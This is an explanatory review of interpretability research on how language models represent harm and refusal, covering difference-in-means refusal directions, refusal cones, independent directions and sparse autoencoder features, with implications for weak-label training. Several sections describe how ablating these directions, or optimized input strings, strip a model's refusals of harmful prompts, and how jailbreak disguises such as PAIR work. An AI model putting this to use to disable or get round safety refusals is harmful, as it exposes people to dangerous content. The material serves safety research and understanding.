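# One direction or many: how language models represent harm and refusal, and what that means for training with weak labels

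## What it means for harm or refusal to have a direction

Chat assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then train these models further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Since 2024, researchers have looked inside the models for the signals behind those refusals. They can find one signal that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse, both in the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. They disagree about whether each signal is a single line through the space of those numbers, a wider region of it, or a loose family of separate signals for separate kinds of harm.

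Developers seldom have perfect labels for training, so it matters whether a model represents harm as one concept or many. A few rough labels may be enough if the model already has a single concept of harm, because training only needs to elicit it. But if the model has many separate concepts, labels for fraud and malware may barely change how it handles hate speech or self-harm.

### Activations, directions and probes

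A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation has 1,536 numbers in one model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 in a larger model of the same family (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*).

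Two numbers mark a point on a flat map, and an activation made of 5,120 numbers marks a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. A direction is a fixed line through that space. The activation's position along the line is a single number, which researchers read as the strength of some concept. This reading depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models represent concepts as vectors.

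The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

They usually then divide r by its own length, so that it has length 1.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns a direction through training. It takes an activation x and computes σ(w·x + b). Here w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the output is near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones, and the resulting weights w are a direction.

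Researchers compare two directions a and b using cosine similarity, which is a·b divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so researchers also intervene on the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation, x + αr, and see how the model's behaviour changes. In ablation, they remove the part of the activation along the direction, x − (x·r)r, and check whether the behaviour persists. If refusals disappear under ablation, they depended on something along that direction.

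### An example with two numbers

Suppose a toy model has activations of only two numbers, and four prompts produce the values in the table.

| Prompt | Activation | Reading on the pooled direction | Reading on the fraud-only direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help with fraud | (7, 1) | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Request for malware | (1, 5) | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Harmless request A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Harmless request B | (1, −2) | −1.0 | 0.3 |

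The harmful prompts average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (1, −1), so the difference-in-means direction is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Readings on this pooled direction separate the two groups easily. Steering harmless request A by the full (3, 4) moves it to (4, 4), where its reading is 5.6, higher than either harmful prompt's. Ablation moves the fraud request from (7, 1) to (4, −3) and reduces its reading to zero.

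The toy model's single harm direction combines two rather different directions, one for each kind of harm. Fraud minus the harmless average is (6, 2), and malware minus the harmless average is (0, 6). The cosine similarity between them is 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. The pooled direction is their average, so it has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with each and is still serviceable for both.

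Whether harm has one direction or many matters when the labels are incomplete. A developer with labels for fraud but none for malware would find the fraud-only direction and set a threshold halfway between the fraud score of 7.0 and the harmless average of 0.6, at about 3.8. The malware request scores 2.5 and passes as harmless. If malware had been closer to fraud, the same labels would have been enough to catch it. How close the categories are in real models is an empirical question, and most of the dispute is about how to measure it.

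### The 2024 experiment

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues started the dispute with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at several token positions after the user's instruction. They compared these candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept one per model.

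Then they tested the effect of removing the direction (ablation) and of adding it (steering). For the ablation test, they used 100 harmful prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. They checked the answers for stock refusal phrases and used a separate classifier to judge whether the content was safe. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, ablation reduced the share of refusals from 0.95 to 0.01 and the share of safe answers from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores differ because an answer that doesn't refuse can still be harmless. For the steering test, they added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too, including a request about the benefits of yoga.

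Ablation showed that refusal of these prompts depended on the direction, and steering showed that the direction could produce refusal where there had been no reason for it. Ablation left general abilities mostly intact, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues later repeated the ablation on Llama 3 8B and measured a drop on that test from 52.8 to 48.7, so the direction carries something besides refusal. Arditi and colleagues also found the direction in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so refusal training apparently builds on a signal that was already there.

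The paper's title is stronger than its design supports. JailbreakBench covers ten categories of harm, but Arditi and colleagues treated them as one set and extracted no direction for any single category. As the toy example shows, a pooled direction can work well whether or not the categories' own directions coincide. Arditi and colleagues also left out refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining a question that lacks the necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) rightly object that this earlier work "collapses diverse safety violations into a single behavioral class". But Arditi and colleagues called their finding an existence proof, and they allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

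### Weak labels

Weak labels are imperfect labels from a supervisor less capable than the model being trained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied them as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise models that understand a task better than they do. They trained a small model on correct labels, then used it to label new examples, with some mistakes. They fine-tuned a large model on these weak labels. To measure the best the large model could do, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct labels.

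If the large model simply copied its supervisor, it would end up no better than the supervisor. When it does better, Burns and colleagues call the effect weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, which gives a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the student does no better than the supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling.

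On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when an added training term rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two answers a person would prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%.

Burns and colleagues' explanation for the good cases is that a strong model should already represent many of the relevant concepts, so the supervisor only has to elicit them. That ought to be easier when a concept is "salient" inside the model. One possible measure of salience is how well a linear probe, which looks for a single direction, can read the concept. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When they first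 fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the right concept easier to read along a single direction.

That is encouraging for a concept that already lies along one direction. Burns and colleagues leave open what makes a concept easy to elicit and why reward modelling went so badly. A person's preference between two answers mixes accuracy, tone, helpfulness and safety, so the poor result would fit the idea that concepts spread over many directions are harder to elicit. It would fit other explanations too, and Burns and colleagues did not test this one.

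A supervisor may make mistakes across every harm category, or it may label some categories well and omit others. These experiments did not isolate the second kind of failure. Label coverage is the set of harm categories that the labels include. In the toy example, the fraud labels were perfectly accurate, but the detector still missed malware.

### Three claims behind "more than one direction"

Several groups have since argued that a single direction is too simple an account. They have not all been arguing for the same thing.

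Wollschläger and colleagues claim that several directions can each control refusal. They searched for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal, which they call cones, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. This claim is about control, so it could hold even in a model that represents all harmful requests alike, if that model had several mechanisms linking harm to refusal.

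Joad and colleagues claim that refusals given for different reasons have different directions. A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, is too vague to answer, or presumes that the model has a body. The directions for 11 such types of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along any of them made the model refuse at about the same rate. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared the directions for harmful requests and for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions, in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The cosine similarity was 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

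The two directions overlap a good deal, although a cosine similarity of 0.252 would be close to unrelated in two dimensions. Gemma 2 9B has activations of 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since both directions start from the same harmless prompts. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is based on only ten prompts of each kind.

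The remaining claim is that different harms have different directions, but some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, from racial hate to employment scams. In all but one layer, a single line accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 probe directions. Taken at face value, this means the model has nearly one harm direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones in a closely related Llama model. However, all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts for contrast, which could make them look more alike than the harms are.

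None of these claims implies another. A model could have unrelated signals for fraud and malware that both feed one refusal direction. Ablating that direction would stop every refusal, as in the 2024 experiment, even though the harms have different directions. Another model could have a single signal for all harms and a separate one for vague questions, with both triggering the same control. Harm would then have one direction, but refusals would have different directions depending on the reason.

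For weak labels, the claim about different harms matters most. Training on labels that cover some harms can generalize to harms they omit only if the model represents both similarly enough. The number of routes to refusal does not determine whether this happens. A model with five routes could still learn about malware from labels for fraud, and a model with only one could fail to.

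## Searches for every direction that controls refusal

Subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector, so the 2024 experiment could not show whether other refusal directions exist. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them by optimization. They specified what a refusal direction should do, then adjusted a random vector in small steps until it did that.

### Two properties and a constraint

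Their specification has two parts. Under monotonic scaling, the model should become more likely to refuse as they add more of the direction. Under surgical ablation, the model without the direction should answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse and respond to harmless prompts as before.

They turned this into a loss, a number that the optimization minimizes. One term is low when the model refuses harmless requests with the direction added, and another is low when it answers harmful requests with the direction ablated. The third, the retain loss, protects normal behaviour by comparing the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without the ablation, and it grows as the two diverge. These terms conflict with each other. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, giving the retain loss more weight at first reduced the side effects while the directions stayed almost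 as effective, but past a certain weight the search no longer found directions that worked.

For training, they combined 1,184 harmful instructions from SALAD-Bench, which draws on many sources, with the same number of harmless ones. The search also needs a target text for each prompt, either a refusal or an answer. They generated these with the same model, by steering with the ordinary difference-in-means direction and by ablating it. The search therefore favoured directions that reproduce the effects of that direction.

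The best single direction from this search controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction. On JailbreakBench, Llama 3 8B answered 80.3% of harmful prompts with the new direction ablated and 79.7% with the difference-in-means direction ablated. Ablating the new direction did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average, so part of the damage in earlier work came from the difference-in-means method and had little to do with refusal.

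### From one direction to a cone

The same loss can serve for a whole region. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for N basis vectors b₁ to b_N, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, such that every mixture of them controls refusal. The refusal cone is the set of mixtures:

cone = all vectors c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c_N b_N with every cᵢ ≥ 0, leaving out the zero vector

In two dimensions the cone is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows. The training loss covered the basis vectors and random directions from inside the cone. It included the basis vectors specifically because they form the cone's edges, which tend to fail first.

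A toy model shows why the coefficients can't be negative. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's components along two perpendicular directions, u and v, add up to more than 5. A harmful prompt has components of 4 along u and 3 along v, so the total is 7 and the model refuses. Ablating u leaves a total of 3, and ablating v leaves 4, so either one stops the refusal. Ablating any combination of u and v with positive coefficients also stops it, and adding any of these directions to a harmless prompt's activation raises the total. Adding u minus v, which has a negative coefficient, raises one component by as much as it lowers the other, so the total doesn't change. Ablating u minus v turns (4, 3) into (3.5, 3.5), which still adds up to 7, so the model still refuses.

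Wollschläger and colleagues checked each of their cones, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. The figure of up to five dimensions is approximate, because ablating the weakest sampled directions gradually becomes less effective at suppressing refusal as dimensions are added. In the Qwen 2.5 family this decline was faster in the smaller models, so larger models appear to support more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that activation vectors with more entries leave more room for perpendicular directions that control refusal.

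In Gemma 2 2B, the cone of directions that control refusal seems to have at most four dimensions. At five dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became much less effective. In a second test, the researchers drew several directions from a cone and kept whichever worked best for each prompt. The success rate rose with the cone's dimension up to four, then levelled off. With only a few draws, this method also had a higher success rate than sampling the same number of answers under a single direction, which suggests that different directions work best on different prompts. With many draws, the randomness of the answers mattered more than the choice of direction.

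Inducing refusal was easier than removing it. In the Qwen models, nearly all directions in the larger cones still made the model refuse harmless requests, even in cones where many directions no longer removed refusal when ablated. A cone's dimension therefore depends on whether one counts directions that induce refusal or directions that remove it.

### Right angles and independence

It is tempting to read perpendicular directions as separate mechanisms. At the moment of ablation the reasoning holds. If directions p and q are at right angles, then p·q = 0, and removing q from an activation x leaves the reading on p alone:

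p·(x − (q·x)q) = p·x − (q·x)(p·q) = p·x

But the next layer computes its update from the altered activation, and that update can have a part along p. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and ablated each in turn on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They then proposed a stricter standard. Two directions p and q have representational independence if, at every layer,

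cos(x, p) = cos(x with q ablated, p), and cos(x, q) = cos(x with p ablated, q)

Here x is the activation at that layer. The ablation also applies at all earlier layers, so the test picks up knock-on effects. To find such directions, they added a penalty for any change in these similarities. The penalty covered only the first 90% of layers because applying it closer to the output constrained the model too much.

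Starting from the difference-in-means direction, they searched for a direction independent of it, then for another independent of both, and so on until they had five. Runs varied a lot, so they trained several candidates for each of the five and kept the best. Ablating any one of these directions alone had a much larger effect than ablating a random vector, but the effects were smaller than before and shrank with each new direction. Ablating the first led the model to answer roughly 36% of harmful prompts, compared with 53% to 80%, depending on the model, for the difference-in-means direction.

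In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each independent direction added to the combination. It passed that of difference-in-means at the fourth direction and gained little after that. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions belong to distinct mechanisms.

They also asked whether ordinary input can reach these directions, since a direction that no text activates would do little to explain how the model normally refuses. They optimized strings of text to weaken the first independent direction. The strings did weaken it, and the model then complied about as often as it did when they ablated the direction directly. This is good evidence that input can reach the direction, but weaker evidence that the direction caused the compliance, because the optimization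 also pushed the model towards complying by other routes.

### What safety training adds

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found several directions without specifying what a refusal direction should do. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which already refuses plainly worded harmful requests, to also refuse harmful requests disguised using published jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are ways of wording a prompt so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. The researchers then compared the model's activations before and after this training.

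They summarized the change by fitting a linear map, Wx + b, that predicts each activation after training from the activation x before training. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I captures the change. They split W − I into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how much of the change each accounts for.

One direction dominated the shift that occurred when the model learned from labelled examples, and it alone explained the shift in the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then grew, peaking around layer 20 of 32. The dominant direction predicted refusal accurately in later layers, and removing it at layer 25 left the model unable to refuse the disguised prompts.

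Pan and colleagues traced each of the smaller directions back to the words that activated it and found that these directions had more specific meanings. At layer 14, one responded to words that set a hypothetical scene, such as "imagine" and "fictional". Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. A third responded when an imaginary scenario came with a demand for a cheerful opening line, a combination typical of an automated jailbreak called PAIR. Removing this third direction stopped the model from refusing PAIR prompts, but it still refused the other kinds.

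These directions seem to be smaller inputs to the dominant one. Pan and colleagues estimated how much each layer-14 direction contributes to the dominant direction at layer 25. The layer-14 version of the dominant direction scored 0.52, the ChatGPT and PAIR directions scored about 0.09 each, and the hypothetical-scene direction scored −0.11, so hypothetical framing pushed the model away from refusing.

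The smaller directions all represent how a request is packaged rather than a kind of harm. The study's design made that likely, because Pan and colleagues built their training data by applying a range of disguises to the same set of harmful requests. The method also detects only what training changed, so, as they point out, it may miss features the model already had, such as recognizing toxic content. If Llama already had a separate signal for each harm category, this analysis could miss all of them.

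How well the training generalized depended on how the harmful prompts were disguised. After training on 80 examples of each disguise, the model answered at most 12% of test prompts in the four disguises that Pan and colleagues report alongside their own. When they reworded prompts to remove the cues the model had come to rely on, it answered 42%, even though its training had included reworded examples. Some of the apparent improvement in refusing harm came from recognizing a style of prompt.

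### A faster search, and models that reason

Searching for a cone is slow because every step runs the model forwards and backwards over whole answers. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) presents a faster method that needs only one pass over the prompts. It uses a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a classifier that repeatedly relearns which directions matter from a quantity called the Average Gradient Outer Product (AGOP).

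The method starts from activations for pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, with similar topics and sentence structure. A classifier learns to tell them apart by measuring distances between activations, which lets it draw curved boundaries. For each activation xᵢ, the method then computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest, and averages over all n activations:

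M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

M is a matrix that records which directions the classifier is most sensitive to. The method uses M to reweight the distances, trains the classifier again, and repeats. The leading eigenvectors of the final M are the refusal directions, in order of importance. This took seconds on a laptop, while the cone search took hours.

Winninger applied it mainly to Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, ablating the difference-in-means direction alone led the model to answer 80% of harmful prompts. In Qwen 3 8B, the same intervention led to answers on only 7%. Ablating the first direction from the new method raised this to 20%, three directions to 62% and five to 73%. No intervention worked well on Qwen 3 14B, which answered 19% with five directions ablated. This fits the finding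 that larger models spread refusal over more dimensions, although four sizes of one family are weak evidence of a trend.

The extra directions do not form a refusal cone in Wollschläger and colleagues' sense. When Winninger steered Qwen 3 8B along the second direction, the model refused some harmless requests but soon produced nonsense. The third and fourth directions had almost no effect, and the fifth had none. Ablating the later directions was also much less effective without the first. They seem to help remove refusal but not cause it, so they are poor candidates for separate refusal mechanisms. Winninger leaves open whether the directions fail to form a cone because of an implementation mistake or because of the real shape of the subspace.

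There are also reasons to be cautious about some of the numbers. Ablating random directions had no effect on the 8B and 14B models, but in the 1.7B model it raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect in that model is general damage from ablation. The two language models that judged the answers agreed only 84% of the time.

In reasoning models, refusal may also depend on the reasoning the model writes. In experiments on 100 harmful instructions, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering had less effect when the researchers held the written reasoning fixed than when the model rewrote it under steering. Inserting reasoning from a steered run into an unsteered model also shifted its answers. Winninger's edits stayed in place while the model reasoned, so the text could change along with the activations. But the search used activations from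 the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, so it could miss any effect the reasoning has on refusal.

### Separate mechanisms, or several entrances to one

The dimensions of a cone do not correspond to harm categories. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction on the same pool of harmful prompts and towards the same target answers. A direction that controlled refusal only for fraud would have performed poorly on the rest of the pool, so the search selected against directions that would reveal separate categories. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

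One of Winninger's comparison methods comes closer to separating kinds of harm. It groups harmful prompts by topic, computes a difference-in-means direction for each group, and keeps the directions that are least alike. In Qwen 3 4B, ablating one of these directions led the model to answer 45% of harmful prompts, and ablating five raised that to 91%. Five directions from Winninger's rerun of the cone search reached 56%. In that model, directions from different topics therefore seem to have distinct effects on refusal. In the 8B model, the advantage over the cone search mostly disappeared (37% versus 34%). Winninger also measured success over all prompts together, so the results don't show whether each direction controls refusals on its own topic.

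It is also unclear whether the independent directions are separate mechanisms. The toy model has only one mechanism, a threshold on the total of u and v, yet its two directions would pass Wollschläger and colleagues' tests. Each controls refusal, and so does every mixture in the wedge between them. Ablating u leaves v unchanged, and in a real model, whose activations have thousands of other numbers, the activation's cosine similarity with the v direction would barely change. Ablating both directions also prevents refusal on more prompts than ablating one. For example, a prompt with u = 6 and v = 3 still triggers refusal when only v is ablated, but not when both are.

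N perpendicular directions can all have a cosine similarity of 1/√N with the same line, which is about 0.45 for five directions. So even if a model's refusal depended on a single line, five perpendicular directions could each control it. This wouldn't explain why larger models support more dimensions, since the 1/√N limit is the same however many entries the activations have.

The independence test answers one version of the objection, because it would detect a second direction that worked only because ablating it weakened the first. It can't rule out two signals that stay separate for most of the network and meet near the end. They could easily meet in the final 10% of layers, which the penalty left out.

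There is a more general reason to doubt that behaviour can identify a mechanism. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that later layers ignore some directions, at least for small interventions. Adding any of these directions to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect on the output, so infinitely many vectors have that effect. They also used two methods to extract vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness but not refusal. The two vectors for each trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but produced similar scores. The pair at −0.54 is a little suspicious, since two vectors pointing away from each other might score alike because neither had much effect, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on that pair.

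The most direct evidence that different directions can control refusal through much the same mechanism comes from *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026). In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared three refusal vectors, one from difference-in-means and two from different kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another. For each vector, they traced a circuit, a set of about a tenth of the connections between the model's parts that reproduced at least 85% of the steering effect. The circuits overlapped by roughly 90%, and a circuit traced with one vector also carried the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

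So vectors that look quite different can work through nearly the same mechanism. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports a similar redundancy in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Two methods for choosing the 1% of weights most relevant to refusal shared only 3 to 6% of their combined choices, but editing either set made the model refuse. The paper treats this as support for multiple independent directions, but many ways to trigger one mechanism would produce the same result.

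Models may also differ in what their refusals draw on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped progressively larger slices of moral content between matched requests in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's moral judgements shifted further as the slice grew, but the effect on its refusals levelled off at that of a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content, so the plateau doesn't show that a single direction controls refusal. In a smaller comparison, Llama's refusals drew on moral content more broadly.

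It seems more likely that several directions trigger the same mechanism for refusing harmful requests than that each has its own. The evidence is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues worked with vectors that nobody had selected for independence. Tracing circuits for Wollschläger and colleagues' five independent directions would be a direct test. If those circuits overlapped as heavily as the ones for Cheng and colleagues' vectors, it would be hard to argue for separate mechanisms. If they didn't, the independence test would have detected something that the toy model can't reproduce.

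## Comparing refusals given for different reasons

The searches for refusal cones used one mixed pool of harmful prompts. Another approach is to sort prompts by the reason for refusing, extract a direction for each reason, and compare the directions.

### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. They built 11 sets of prompts from four public datasets. Six sets concern safety and content policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Two concern the model's abilities and contain requests for something it can't do, such as transcribing a recording, or requests that treat it as a person. Two contain requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that sound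 dangerous.

For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. Ten of the sets drew their harmless prompts from the same pool. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Type of prompt | Cosine similarity with the general safety direction | Share of harmless prompts refused under moderate steering | Share of refusals left after ablating a safety direction |
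|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Crime | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Safety (second dataset) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Over-refusal | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Ambiguous | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
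| Incomplete | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The cosine similarity between two directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it varies widely. The directions for crime and hate speech are almost the same, at 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests are nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. A clustering algorithm split the 11 directions into two groups, one from the safety, policy and over-refusal sets and the other from the four sets about ability or clarity.

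These differences are too large to be sampling noise. When Joad and colleagues repeatedly sampled 32 prompts of the same type, the directions they got had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Several pools held fewer than 64 suitable prompts, so any two samples from them had to overlap, but the overlap is very unlikely to account for the gap between 0.95 and 0.5.

Topic is a more serious worry, because a direction for hate speech might only reflect talk about ethnic groups. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every prompt, and each type of refusal spanned many topics. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then steered Gemma with directions built from the rewritten prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited those limits rose from 6 to 26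 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the stated reason only slightly, and two had no effect. So the directions track the reason for refusing to some degree, but this experiment only weakly supports the stronger claim that topic hardly matters.

The source of the prompts also affects how similar the directions are. The second safety set comes from the same dataset as the four sets about ability and clarity. It falls in the safety group, but its direction is closer to the one for ambiguous requests (0.72) than to the general safety direction (0.66), which comes from a different dataset.

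The over-refusal set's name is misleading, because its direction contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with safe prompts that resemble them. This makes it another safety direction with a stricter baseline. In a separate check, Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused with harmless prompts it had answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one, which compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. The usual comparison mixes harmfulness with refusal, and this result suggests that much of what it captures is harmfulness.

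### Why steering and ablation seem to disagree

Steering along any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. Their 200 test prompts were split equally among harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful prompts it answered, harmless prompts it refused, and harmless prompts it answered, so both refusal rates started at 50%. At the strongest setting, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts.

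When steering makes a model refuse nearly everything, the directions look much the same, but they differ at moderate strength, as the table shows. The safety and policy directions made Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 38% to 40% for the other four. In Qwen, however, steering along the direction for incomplete requests had no effect, leaving both rates at about 50%. At the weakest setting in the sweep of steering strengths, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of harmless prompts, well below its supposed starting rate, so the ordering of the directions is more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

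Simple geometry would explain much of this. Adding a vector of length α along one direction also moves the activation along any other direction, by α times the cosine similarity between the two. If refusal depends mainly on the general safety direction, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it could still have the same effect, but would need a little over three times the strength. Geometry is at best part of the explanation, though, because the direction for unqualified advice had the largest effect on harmless prompts even though its similarity was only 0.51.

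Ablation tests whether a refusal needs the direction. For each type of refusal, Joad and colleagues took 47 prompts that Gemma refused and ablated a direction derived from safety prompts. Refusals of crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics disappeared. On the four types unrelated to safety, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts, so more than half of the original refusals needed the safety direction and the rest did not. Llama and Qwen kept 11% to 49% of refusals on the same four types, but those figures are hard to interpret because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts based on what Gemma refused.

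They also ablated the direction for each type separately and tested the effect on a pool of refused prompts from all 11 types. If each type had its own mechanism, ablating its direction should remove refusals of that type and leave the others in place. In Gemma, almost none of the directions removed many refusals. The general safety direction removed 1.8%, and the crime direction, which had the largest effect, removed 14%. These effects are too small to show whether each direction mainly affects its own type.

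Joad and colleagues report that a direction mixed from all 11 sets removed far more refusals, 70% to 87% depending on the model, and they take this as a sign of a shared core. But in their appendix, the figures for Gemma and Llama come from the best of five samples of short, clearly refused questions, and the figure for Qwen comes from a selection of safety prompts from a single dataset. The evenly mixed direction averaged only 35% to 46%. In Gemma, the direction built from that selection of safety prompts removed 76% of refusals, while the general safety direction, built from the same dataset, removed 1.8%. The choice of prompts seems to affect ablation at least as much as the type of refusal does.

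### Shared and specialized features

A sparse autoencoder can describe activations in more detail than a single direction can. It is a second neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and most are inactive for any given prompt. Researchers hope that individual features are easier to interpret than the whole activation. The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer.

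For each of the 11 types, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, then averaged the directions of the top ten. Steering with these averages raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, much as before, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

Of the top 1,000 features for each type of refusal, between 878 and 893, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. Two random lists of that length would share only about 61. The size of this common core is uncertain, though, because 1,000 is a generous cutoff when so few features are active at once. Features near the bottom of each list may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and the shared harmless prompts would make the same features more likely to appear in every list. Some sharing would still explain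 why the directions have such similar effects.

The features outside the core were more specialized. Some responded to requests for drawings or audio transcription, and others to requests for stock tips or exact predictions. Joad and colleagues used a language model to name each feature from the prompts that activated it most, and some names depended heavily on which set of prompts it used. The model named one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" on the crime set and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on the set of unsupported requests. This feature may represent something that neither name describes.

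The specialized features may affect the wording of a refusal. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests beyond its abilities, it refused harmful prompts by citing its limits as an AI. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand. These differences were weaker in Llama. For example, steering it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced an ordinary safety refusal.

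Other work with sparse autoencoders suggests that the core may not be fixed. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress other features earlier in the network. These backup features could sustain some refusals after ablation even if they normally play no part in them.

### Questions about the model itself

Khindkar and Povarova compared only two types of refused prompt, harmful requests and questions about the model itself, but in more detail. The directions for the two types had a cosine similarity of 0.252 in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was about the same in a middle layer (0.28) but rose to 0.39 in later layers.

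To look for separate effects, they ablated the 250 sparse autoencoder features most associated with each type of refusal and tested Gemma on 20 prompts of each type. Before ablation, Gemma refused all of the prompts. Ablating the harm features reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the features associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35% and refusals of harmful requests to 95%. Ablating random features changed nothing.

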